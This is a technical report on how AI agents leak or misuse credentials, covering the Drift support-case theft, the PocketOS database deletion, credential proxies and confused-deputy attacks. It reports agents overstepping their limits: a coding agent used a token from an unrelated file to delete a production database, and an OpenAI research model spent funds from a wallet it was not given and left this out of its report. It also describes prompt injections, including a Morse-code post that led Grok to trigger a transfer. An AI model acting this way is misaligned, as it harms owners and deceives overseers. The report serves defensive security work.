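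Support cases contain credentials for much the same reason session transcripts do. Suppose a customer's script can't connect to Cloudflare. The customer copies the failed command, which includes an API token, into a support request so that the staff can see what went wrong. The staff solve the problem and close the case, but the token stays in the text. Anyone who can read the case can use the token, even without other access to the customer's systems.

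The keys in such a collection can belong to thousands of organisations. Even if they are rare, a program can search for them easily. If one case in a thousand contained a working key, a thief who exported 200,000 cases would get 200 keys.

After the theft, Cloudflare wrote tools to scan the stolen data for credentials the thieves could find. The tools searched for known token formats and for strings random enough to be keys, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare rotated all of them and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. It was well placed to notice misuse because the tokens give access to its own service.

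The thieves may have obtained more than 104 credentials from those cases, because the tools Cloudflare describes were designed to find its own secrets. A customer could also have pasted in a database password or another company's API key, which Cloudflare can't revoke or monitor, so it told customers to treat everything they had ever put in a support case as compromised. Cloudflare doesn't give the number of cases, so we can't work out how often customers paste in keys.

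Cloudflare rotated the tokens as it found them, mostly between 26 and 29 August. Any that still worked when the thieves took them therefore stayed usable for about nine to twelve more days. On 2 September, 16 days after the export, customers learned that they needed to replace other credentials.

On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thieves used the secret scanner TruffleHog to send Cloudflare a request checking whether a customer's API token still worked. The token was not valid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the thieves got it, but suggests that they may have found it in another Drift customer's data. If so, they were using text stolen from one company to try to get into an account at another while the thefts were still going on.

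### What revocation missed

On 20 August, Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security notes that the announcement didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. An administrator who followed the instructions would have had no reason to search old support cases for passwords. Cloudflare saw no sign at the time that the notice concerned its own account.

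Salesloft also wrongly told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. Larsen and colleagues confirmed on 28 August that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every credential stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

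Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys that identified Drift to the other services. For connections that used API keys, each customer had to log in to each service, revoke the old key and create a new one. Credentials in the stolen text were even harder to deal with, because somebody first had to find them.

Even a careful company may be unable to tell exactly what the thieves saw. *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift*, a statement by the tax software company Avalara, says that the results of the thieves' searches can't be reconstructed from Salesforce's logs. Avalara searched its support cases for customers' credentials and had found none when it published the statement.

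### Stolen data and further break-ins

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and Cloudflare's investigation also put the number of affected organisations in the hundreds. In early September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The 700 may include organisations where a stolen token failed, and the 22 leaves out any company that had not confirmed an impact publicly, so neither figure is a count of companies whose Salesforce data the thieves copied.

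The companies' own statements describe quite different outcomes:

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | The thieves copied the text of its support cases |
| Avalara | They searched its Salesforce account and could see contacts, cases and billing items |
| Elastic | They didn't affect its Salesforce account, but one email account was exposed through Drift Email |
| Qualys | The campaign affected it, but not its production systems or the customer data on its platform |
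| Okta | They tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed |
| Sophos | It had never connected its Drift chatbot to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk |

The table draws on Elastic, Qualys' *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (2025), Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Sophos (2025), and the Cloudflare and Avalara statements.

None of these companies reports that the thieves used a credential from the stolen text to break into another system. The best-known report of such a break-in concerns the food delivery company Grubhub, which confirmed in January 2026 that intruders had downloaded data from some of its systems. SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, reports that the intruders are believed to have used credentials stolen in the Drift attacks, and that they took data from Zendesk, Grubhub's customer support platform. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and Grubhub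 hasn't publicly confirmed how the intruders got in.

The sources said the extortion group ShinyHunters was responsible. Google's Austin Larsen had told Krebs on Security in September that there was no compelling evidence linking that group to the Drift thefts. Both accounts could be true if the thieves passed on what they had found, or if the groups overlap. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal of the security firm AppOmni suggests there is some overlap. He also says that API keys and other secrets from the stolen data remain valid until each customer rotates them, so a break-in five months later is plausible.

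It is more doubtful that the Drift breach led to a second incident. In November 2025, Salesforce found that somebody was using tokens issued to Gainsight, whose software also connects to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* linked this to secrets from the Drift breach. But Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* reports that the intruders had a file of 285 tokens, dating from October 2017 to August 2023. By late November 2025, only about 23% still existed in Gainsight's systems. Gainsight concludes that somebody collected the tokens around August 2023, two years before the Drift thefts.

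The ages of the tokens show when somebody made the list, but not when the intruders obtained it. The intruders could have found an old copy in 2025, in Drift's data or elsewhere. Mandiant never identified the source, and Gainsight's logs covered only the previous year. A link to Drift is therefore possible, but no published evidence supports it.

A break-in at Klue, which sells market intelligence software, is a clearer repeat of the first part of the Drift case. In June 2026, attackers entered Klue's systems with an API credential that Klue had created for a pilot project in 2022 and then abandoned. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes how they changed Klue's software to collect customers' OAuth tokens, which they used to copy data from Salesforce and other services. Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through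 Klue supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the password manager LastPass was one of the victims and that its stolen data included support case information. LastPass doesn't report finding credentials in those support cases.

### Which limits would have helped

The evidence is strongest for restricting access by IP address, because the thieves tried a stolen token on Okta, which had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from approved addresses. Salesforce refused the thieves' requests because they came from other addresses. The restriction is a Salesforce feature, so the evidence doesn't depend on trusting Okta's products.

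If the thieves had sent their requests from inside Drift's AWS environment, the requests might have come from an approved address. Okta adds that many services don't offer address restrictions. Setting them up for Salesforce also took considerable effort, because all of Okta's employees first had to connect through a network with known addresses.

Okta also recommends DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, much as device-bound session credentials do for a browser. But the thieves were inside Drift's systems and had copied other secrets from them, so they might also have copied a key stored next to the tokens.

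Narrower scopes would have reduced what a working token could reach. The Drift credential for Cloudflare's account could list every kind of record and export all support cases. A chatbot that passes on visitors' enquiries needs to create records, but it probably does not need to read years of correspondence.

Shorter token lifetimes would have done less to prevent the export itself, because the thieves needed less than four minutes and had refresh tokens as well as access tokens. Gainsight has since made each of its refresh tokens work only once. If a thief uses one first, the real program's next attempt fails, and somebody may investigate. Expiry dates help more against old credentials, such as Gainsight's tokens from 2017 and the key from Klue's abandoned project.

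Keeping secrets out of support text would have protected customers even after the export. Asking customers not to paste them in isn't enough, since Cloudflare never requested keys in support cases and its search still found 104. A company could scan each message when it arrives and remove anything that looks like a key, using tools like those Cloudflare wrote after the theft. The scanner would still miss many ordinary passwords, as Apiiro's tests of gitleaks and TruffleHog suggest. Deleting the text of closed cases after a set time would reduce the number of secrets left in them.

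### What carries over to a single agent

The thieves took the Drift tokens from the vendor's cloud environment, not through a leak by the model, and could have done the same if Drift had been an ordinary contact form. The case is therefore no evidence about how often agents print keys or fall for prompt injection. It also doesn't show how many victims a leak from the small company's agent would have, because Drift's vendor held tokens for many customers, while that agent holds twenty credentials for one company.

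As in the Drift theft, a thief could use an agent's stolen tokens to look for more keys. With the mail token, they could search the mailbox for passwords that colleagues had sent each other. They could search team chat and the issue tracker in the same way with the tokens for those services. The credentials that passed through the weak relays in Liu and colleagues' study suggest that the agent's session transcripts are worth searching too. The company should therefore count both the service that each credential opens and the further keys a thief could find with it.

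The small company could also lose a key the way Cloudflare's customers did. When an agent fails, a developer may paste part of its transcript into a support request, and the vendor then stores any key in that part. If someone later breaks into the vendor's records, the company has to work out what it sent. Cloudflare lets customers download their past cases to check this. With a vendor that doesn't, the company would need its own copy of each request or have to replace every key the agent might have printed.

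## Scoped and short-lived keys, and the PocketOS deletion

A key with broad permissions can do serious damage even if nobody steals it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations and payments, and its database ran on Railway, a hosting company. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

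*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of the founder, Crane, who published it a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when the data was still missing. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* is Railway's account, which Abdelwahab wrote after the company had recovered the database.

### Two accounts of the deletion

The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk space where a database keeps its data. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token in a single curl request, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

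When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits what happened, but a model's account after the fact is not a record of how it chose the command.

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Where the token was | In a file unrelated to the task | On the user's machine |
| What it was for | Adding and removing web domains | Not stated, but less than it permitted |
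| What it permitted | Every operation, in every environment | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces |
| Narrower tokens | Railway offered none | Railway offered three narrower kinds of access |
| Backups | Gone with the volume; the newest usable copy was three months old | Hidden from the dashboard by the deletion; Railway also keeps copies off site |
| Result | Customers working with a three-month gap | All data recovered |

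Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the result mostly because Crane wrote first. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery, so PocketOS seems to have lost no data permanently. But on Saturday morning, the rental firms that use PocketOS had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

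Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", with full control. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed but that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. He lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace and one project, and users can limit a project token to one environment. A token for the staging environment couldn't have deleted a production volume, so Crane is wrong that all tokens were equally broad.

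But Crane wanted a token for managing domains, presumably those of the live service. Abdelwahab says where the workspace and project tokens work but mentions no way to restrict what they can do there. If no such restriction existed, even a project token for production could have deleted the database. OAuth, the fourth kind of access, has detailed permissions, but Railway designed it for other companies' apps.

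PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands, and Crane believes Cursor's instructions contained similar ones. Such rules work only if the model follows them, whereas the service enforces a token's limits regardless of what the model does.

### Five limits on a key

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the rights its task requires. An owner can apply it to a key in five ways, which would have had quite different effects at PocketOS.

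| Limit | Example | Effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | May change domains but not volumes | Stops it |
| Permitted resources | Staging environment only | Stops it |
| Lifetime | Expires after an hour | Stops it if the token in the file was older than that |
| Spending or volume cap | At most 100 requests an hour | None, because the agent sent one request |
| Binding to a network address | Works only from the office | None if the agent was running there |
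| Binding to a private key | Each request needs a fresh signature | Stops the plain curl command, unless the agent could also use the private key |

Only the first two limits reliably protect against an agent's own mistakes. Lifetimes, caps and binding mainly help against thieves, because an agent already uses a valid key from an approved machine and can often do damage with a single request.

### One repository or the whole account

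The first two limits can matter a lot when a GitHub token is stolen. A classic token, the older kind, can read and change every repository its owner can reach. With a fine-grained token, the owner chooses the repositories and sets read or write access separately for code, issues and other areas.

Suppose the small company has 40 private repositories, and its agent needs to read the code of one, an invoicing program. If a classic token with full access leaks, the thief can copy all 40 repositories, change the code in them and add workflows, as the Salesloft thieves did. If the leaked token can only read the invoicing program's code, the thief can copy that program but can't change the code in the company's repository.

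The token's scope also affects how many more keys the thief finds. At the rate GitGuardian found for internal repositories, about 13 of the company's 40 would contain at least one secret. The narrow token therefore gives the thief roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a secret, although the actual odds depend on how this company handles its secrets.

The same choice limits what planted text can make an agent do. In the 2025 case that Ganesan recounts, a token limited to the public repository would have left the agent with nothing private to publish. Read-only access to the private repositories wouldn't have prevented the leak if the agent could still write to the public one.

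Permissions matter even more when a key is public by design. Korablev (2026), in *Incident Review*, describes an attack on the company 21st, which kept its data at Supabase. Its key for anonymous visitors was public, as such keys normally are. On 26 February 2026 an attacker used it to download the names of every table and column, and then defaced records across the database. The defacement was possible because the key allowed writing where it should have allowed only reading.

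### What a short lifetime protects

An expiry date protects best when an attacker finds a key long after it leaked. Many of the settings files that Apiiro found on GitHub had been public for months, and a one-hour token in any of them would have been useless for nearly all of that time. The same goes for tokens in backups, old transcripts and forks.

Expiry protects much less against a thief who acts quickly. In the infections that Elastic studied, the average delay between theft and use was eight minutes. If a thief copies a one-hour token at a random moment, it will still work eight minutes later 87% of the time.

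A later incident at Railway shows how key lifetimes can matter when a hosting company exposes its customers' keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder who entered Railway's systems on 20 October and decrypted some customers' variables, the settings that Railway passes to their programs. These often include API keys and database passwords. The intruder reached the variables of at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

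Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit. An intruder with access for that long can keep collecting new tokens as old ones expire. Once the company shuts the intruder out, stolen short-lived tokens soon stop working without any action by customers, but a stolen permanent key keeps working until its owner hears about the break-in and replaces it.

### Exchanging a broad login for a narrow token

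A program that uses one-hour tokens needs a way to get new ones. If it keeps a refresh token in the same folder, a thief can take both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard published in 2020, describes a way to keep the long-lived credential elsewhere and give the agent only a temporary token.

In the small company's case, the exchange could work like this:

1. A developer logs in to the company's authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The resulting broad token goes to a small program that the agent can't read.
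2. The agent starts a task that requires reading invoices. The small program sends the broad token to the authorization server and asks for a token that works only for the invoice service, with permission to read.
3. The server checks the broad token and the company's rules. It can refuse the request or grant fewer rights than the program asked for.
4. The server returns a new token with the narrower scope and an expiry of, say, ten minutes.
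5. The agent's tools use the new token. The invoice service refuses any request to change or delete an invoice.
6. If the task takes longer than ten minutes, the small program asks for another token.

If the ten-minute token gets into the transcript, anyone who finds it the next day can't use it because it has expired. The new token can also identify both the developer and the agent, so the service can log that the agent made the request on the developer's behalf.

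The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower or shorter-lived than the old one, so the company has to write that into the server's rules. If the rules let the program request any scope for any task, an agent that can call the program may ask for a broader scope. The broad token also still exists, so the place where it is stored needs protection too, which is the role of vaults and credential proxies.

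Railway offers its customers a remote MCP server with a similar effect. Abdelwahab says that it uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk. The user logs in through the browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. He adds that an agent can't go rogue because it can use only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, since an agent can misuse a permitted tool, for example by making a harmful change in the wrong project.

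### Caps on spending and volume

A cap limits the loss if a key leaks. The simplest cap is a small balance. In February 2026, the wallet of Owockibot, an AI agent that handled cryptocurrency, leaked. The loss was reportedly about $2,100 because the wallet held so little.

However, a wallet's balance can grow without the owner adding money. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by pashpashpash, describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that had its own wallet. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and directed the trading fees to its wallet, so every trade added money. An owner who relies on a small balance to limit losses has to move the surplus out regularly or set the wallet to block transfers above a certain size.

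The lack of a transfer limit also led to losses from the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency orders posted on X, had created the wallet automatically for Grok's account there. An attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker three billion tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts their value at $155,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer said that 80% had come back. A limit would have applied before the transfer, whereas this recovery, as CryptoSlate points out, depended on people cooperating afterwards.

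When an ordinary API key leaks, the loss is often financial. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a physician describes building a medical app with Google's coding agent Antigravity. The physician had told the agent to warn about unsafe practices, but it gave no warning when it put a Gemini API key in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Somebody took the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. A $100 monthly cap would have kept the bill near $100 if Google refused requests above it. With only an email alert, the loss would have depended on how soon the physician read it.

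Many services limit the number of requests instead. Railway's *Public API* lists 100 requests an hour for free accounts, 1,000 on its Hobby plan and 10,000 on its Pro plan. These limits protect Railway from overload more than they protect a customer from a leaked key. A Pro customer may send 50 requests a second, so a script could use up the hourly allowance in 200 seconds. A lower limit for each key would slow a thief who has to copy thousands of records one by one, but wouldn't help when a single request deletes or exports everything.

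### Tokens that need a private key

Okta kept the Drift thieves out of its Salesforce account by restricting which IP addresses could connect. But an agent on a laptop may connect from a different address each day, and a cloud service that runs agents for many customers may use the same addresses for all of them.

DPoP, which Okta recommended after those thefts, ties a token to a private key instead. The standard dates from 2023 and works in four steps:

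1. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public one.
2. When the program asks for a token, it sends the public key and a signed message. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token, or records it alongside.
3. For every later request, the program signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
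4. The service checks that the signature is valid, that the signing key matches the token, and that the proof is recent and belongs to this request.

A thief who finds the token in a transcript can't produce the proof in step 3. Copying an old proof along with the token doesn't help much, because the proof soon expires, and a service that records the unique numbers won't accept it twice.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume went to a general web address, and only the body specified what to delete. On an API built this way, a proof for a harmless request would also be valid for a deletion. A thief would have to intercept the proof and use it almost immediately, so the risk comes from a compromised router or server rather than from old transcripts.

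DPoP also doesn't help if the thief copies the private key. Some computers can prevent copying by keeping the key in a chip that signs messages but never releases the key. Malware on the machine can still use the chip to sign messages, and so can the agent. If Railway's command-line tool had held such a key, Cursor could have deleted the volume by running the tool instead of curl.

Binding therefore controls who can use a credential, but not where the instructions come from. After the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr advised people who run agents' wallets to restrict internet addresses, use API keys with limited permissions and turn off orders from replies on X, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Turning off orders from replies would have stopped that theft, but restricting internet addresses probably would not have, because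 Bankr's own bot made the transfer.

### When a refusal sends the agent looking

Developers often object that narrow keys interrupt work. The PocketOS deletion strengthens this objection, because the incident began with a credential that didn't work. The agent searched the machine and found a stronger credential, whereas a person might have asked a colleague.

An OpenAI research model did something similar, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. Its task was to update a trading prototype on Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no value. OpenAI hadn't given it a wallet with funds, so the model tried publicly available recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses and found a wallet with enough test currency, which it spent. It didn't mention this in its final report to the user. Nobody lost real money, and two cases are too few to show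 how often agents do this, but they show that an agent may use keys its owner didn't give it.

Narrowing one key therefore achieves little if a broader one is in a nearby file. After the PocketOS deletion, a reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, argues that people should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. That is sound advice, but Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. An owner has to check the scope of every credential the agent can find, including forgotten ones.

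It is also hard to know in advance what access an agent will need. A team can start with read access and log refused requests. If the agent needs to change something, a person can approve a token for that task alone, and any excess access ends when the token expires. Reviewing requests takes time, and people who see many of them may approve them without reading, as many do with shell commands. Separate tokens for routine reading and rare, destructive actions would keep the number of requests low.

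Some services offer only full-access keys, but the owner can limit the account instead. A Railway account token reaches everything its account can reach, so PocketOS could have created a second account, invited it only to a staging workspace and created the agent's token from that account. Railway also lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members can't see its variables, logs or settings. With a payment service or model host, a separate account with a small prepaid balance serves the same purpose. The owner then has more accounts to maintain, and some providers charge for each user.

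### Making deletion reversible

A service can also reduce the damage without changing anyone's keys. Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, while one deleted through the API was deleted immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now delays deletions by 48 hours too. Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting backups.

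Crane had asked for a stronger safeguard, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. That would have stopped the deletion before it began, but it would also break the scripts that many customers run unattended at night, whereas a delay lets them keep running.

The delay has already confused at least one user. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon wrote that Railway's tools reported some volumes as deleted when they were still there. The volumes were in their 48-hour waiting period, and meirelon had kept repeating the delete command. An agent could easily make the same mistake and try something more drastic. Railway also emails the owner a link to restore the volume, which helps only if somebody reads the email in time.

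Reversible deletion doesn't protect against copying, because nobody can take back data that a thief has read. Delaying the deletion of a volume also doesn't stop an agent with the database password from erasing the records inside it.

Railway still makes it easy to give an agent broad access. In November 2026, its page for coding agents offered a one-line command to install its tools, and the sample session showed the agent "signed in as you" at the end of the installation. If that login carries all of the user's rights, the agent starts with about as much access as the token in Crane's file gave.

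## Vaults, credential proxies and transcript redaction

Narrow scopes and expiry dates limit the damage from a leaked key, but they don't stop an agent from printing it. Many companies keep keys in a vault because an agent can't print a key it never receives, but some vaults send the key to the agent anyway.

### Two ways to use a stored key

In the simpler design, a program fetches the key from the vault when the agent starts and puts it in an environment variable, as the program from Skverer's company does. The key is then no longer in a plain text file, administrators can replace it in one place, and the vault can log each fetch. But the agent still has the key during the session. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers, so any command can print the key into the transcript.

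The other design uses a credential proxy, a program outside the agent's reach that adds the real credential to an outgoing request. The agent gets only a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands for the key. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) notes that an agent holding a bearer token can reveal it as well as use it. A proxy lets the agent use the credential without being able to reveal it.

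The invoice script from the study of agent skills shows the difference. Its first print statement writes out the whole request header.

| Design | What the script prints | What a thief can do with the printed text |
|---|---|---|
| Vault that hands over the key | The real key | Use the invoice service from anywhere until the key expires or somebody revokes it |
| Credential proxy | The placeholder | Nothing, unless the thief can also send requests through the proxy |

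Corvic and Anthropic both sell a "vault" that works as a credential proxy, so a product's name doesn't show which design it uses. A developer can check by storing a dummy credential and having the agent print its environment variables. If the dummy value appears, the agent would receive real keys too.

### One request through a credential proxy

NVIDIA's OpenShell is software that runs agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network. Suppose the small company's agent needs a list of issues from GitHub. NVIDIA's *Providers*, part of the OpenShell documentation, describes how such a request would work:

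1. A developer registers the GitHub token with OpenShell's gateway, which stores it outside the sandbox.
2. When the sandbox starts, OpenShell sets the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a placeholder.
3. The model writes a curl command that contains `$GITHUB_TOKEN`. The shell inserts the placeholder, and curl sends the request to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks whether the network policy lets curl contact `api.github.com`.
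5. It then checks whether the token belongs with that host, port and path.
6. If both checks succeed, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
7. GitHub's reply comes back to the sandbox, and the harness adds it to the context.

The transcript now contains the command, the list of issues and at most a placeholder for the credential. The copies on the disk, at the router and at the model host contain the same.

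Suppose planted text tells the agent to send its token to `uploads.example.com`, which the network policy permits. Because of the check in step 5, the proxy refuses the request and logs a security finding that contains neither the token nor the placeholder. According to NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, an earlier page with log samples from May 2026, OpenShell did not yet use a credential's list of endpoints to limit which requests could receive the credential. A placeholder sent to any permitted host could have arrived there as the real token, so anyone with an older installation should check which version they have.

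A proxy can only replace a placeholder it can read. OpenShell does this for web requests (HTTP), but not for other protocols or for connections that pass through the proxy still encrypted. Of the small company's twenty credentials, this excludes the SSH key and probably the three database passwords, because most databases use their own protocols. For SSH, CapSeal, built by Jin and colleagues, uses a trusted program called a broker that logs in to the server and runs the command itself. The broker accepts only an approved server, user and type of command, and it limits how much output the agent gets back.

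Registering a key with a proxy doesn't remove copies that already exist, such as the one in Xia and Park's process listing. To avoid creating such copies, NVIDIA tells users in its setup instructions to pass long-lived secrets to OpenShell through an environment variable instead of typing them into the command.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in a sandbox could get at credentials in Corvic Security Vault. Their employer makes the vault, so the result needs independent confirmation. The vault stores each credential in a connector, a record that also contains the address of the credential's service. The code in the sandbox receives only the connector's name. The researchers used two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

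The test consisted of 16 probes, each with an expected result written down beforehand. As a positive control, the code requested the logged-in user's details from GitHub. It put no credential in the request, but GitHub returned the details, so the vault must have added the token on the way. The negative controls were requests that should not receive a credential. Echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no token. OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of a credential, even when the code had access to the GitHub connector. The negative controls were not enough on their own, because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing.

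The researchers also looked for secrets inside the sandbox and found none in its 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs commonly keep credentials. They tried two addresses where a program on a cloud server can request credentials for the server's own account, and both requests timed out.

All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work. FRED requires the key in the URL, but the connector was set up to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. No key leaked. Kenney and colleagues report this as a safe failure and point out that a vault doesn't check whether each service is configured correctly.

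The misconfiguration also weakens the FRED half of the test. FRED never accepted the key, so there is no evidence that the vault attached it to any request, and the key's absence from the echo services' replies means less. The GitHub half is better evidence because the login worked and the negative controls were clean.

The probes were a fixed list of checks rather than an attack. They didn't cover token renewal, services that an attacker has taken over, or redirects, in which a service directs a program to repeat its request at another address and a poorly designed proxy might forward the credential. The researchers searched for common key formats, so they could have missed keys in unusual formats.

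Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They multiplied each threat's likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many rights | 20 | 15 |
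| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The researchers assigned these scores by judgement rather than measuring them with the probes, so the fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that the vault stops half of all prompt injections. The small change for connectors with too many rights makes sense, because a proxy doesn't reduce what a token permits. The large fall for pasted secrets looks optimistic, since a user with a vault can still paste a key into the chat.

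### How OpenShell, Anthropic and OpenAI differ

Anthropic and OpenAI offer credential proxies for agents that run on their own servers. This table compares OpenShell with the designs in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* and OpenAI's *Shell*. For Anthropic, it covers credentials that the agent uses through environment variables.

| | OpenShell | Anthropic's vaults | OpenAI's domain secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
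| Who keeps the real key | The customer's gateway | Anthropic | The customer, who sends it with the request to OpenAI |
| Where the key may go | Listed hosts, ports and paths | Hosts the customer lists, or any host | One domain for each key |
| Where in the request the proxy adds it | Headers and web address; the body only if the customer allows it | Headers and body, unless the customer chooses one | Authorization headers |
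| Placeholder sent to the wrong host | The proxy refuses the request | The request goes out with the placeholder in it | OpenAI doesn't add the real key |

Replacing placeholders in the body of a request is riskier than replacing them in the headers, because the body often contains text the agent is working on. Suppose an agent files a public bug report on GitHub and pastes in debug output that includes the placeholder for its GitHub token. If the proxy replaces placeholders in the body, it puts the real token into the report, and GitHub publishes it. The list of permitted hosts doesn't stop this, because GitHub is on it. Anthropic customers can prevent it by choosing headers only, but if they omit the setting, the proxy replaces placeholders in both headers and body.

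A service's reply can also expose secrets. Anthropic warns that if a program uses a stored secret to request a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. It advises customers to request the session token themselves and store it in the vault. OpenShell's gateway can fetch and renew several kinds of token itself, so the long-lived secret stays outside the sandbox. But its proxy doesn't alter the content of replies either, so a service that repeats the key in an error message would put it in the agent's context.

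OpenAI promises that real credentials don't appear in the text the model sees, but it doesn't explain how it handles replies from the services that receive them. Its sample code sends a dummy key to httpbin, one of the echo services in the Corvic test, and asks the model what it sees. A customer could run that sample to check whether the dummy key comes back.

Some services, most notably Amazon's cloud, require a signature calculated from the key instead of the key itself. A program in Anthropic's sandbox would calculate the signature from the placeholder, and Amazon would reject it. OpenShell's proxy can sign the request again with the real key.

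Anthropic allows 20 credentials in a vault, which would be just enough for the small company if all its credentials worked this way. Anthropic keeps agent transcripts on its servers until the customer deletes them, so a secret that gets into a transcript by another path can stay there indefinitely.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into misusing its authority. An agent behind a credential proxy can't reveal its keys, but it can still become a confused deputy by following an outsider's instructions when it uses them.

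*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One message contains a planted instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only asked for a summary. The finance agent calls the payment tool, which has a valid credential, and the payment goes through. Nobody stole a key, and the payment service has no way to detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

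The proxy still makes the attacker's job harder. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a proxy for agents in healthcare, notes that an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to the proxy but not the keys. The attacker has to work through the agent while it is running, and the proxy can limit the destinations, number and size of requests. These limits make it harder to copy a large database, but they may not stop an unauthorized payment, which takes only one request.

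The company therefore also needs to check what each request does. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the particular values it supplies. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a command that redirected a merchant's payouts to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, because the tool existed and the account number was valid text.

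Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program called ScopeGate that compares each call with rules set by a person, such as a list of approved accounts and a maximum amount. It refused the same command, all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and could try again. An earlier version had approved a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"). A check for amounts above the maximum misses NaN because the comparison is always false. These tests are small, and the tool's developer ran them.

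A related benchmark of 27 models indicates how often such rules might be necessary. The planted text presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%, but individual models varied widely. One flagship model never attempted it, and two of the cheaper ones always did. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful attacks.

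A proxy can enforce some of these rules itself. OpenShell can let an agent read from a service but not delete anything there. CapSeal can also require the request's body to follow a set structure, and it rejects requests in which the agent supplies its own login header. The last rule is useful in a case like PocketOS, where the agent found a real token in a file. A proxy that only replaces placeholders might forward that token unchanged to any permitted host.

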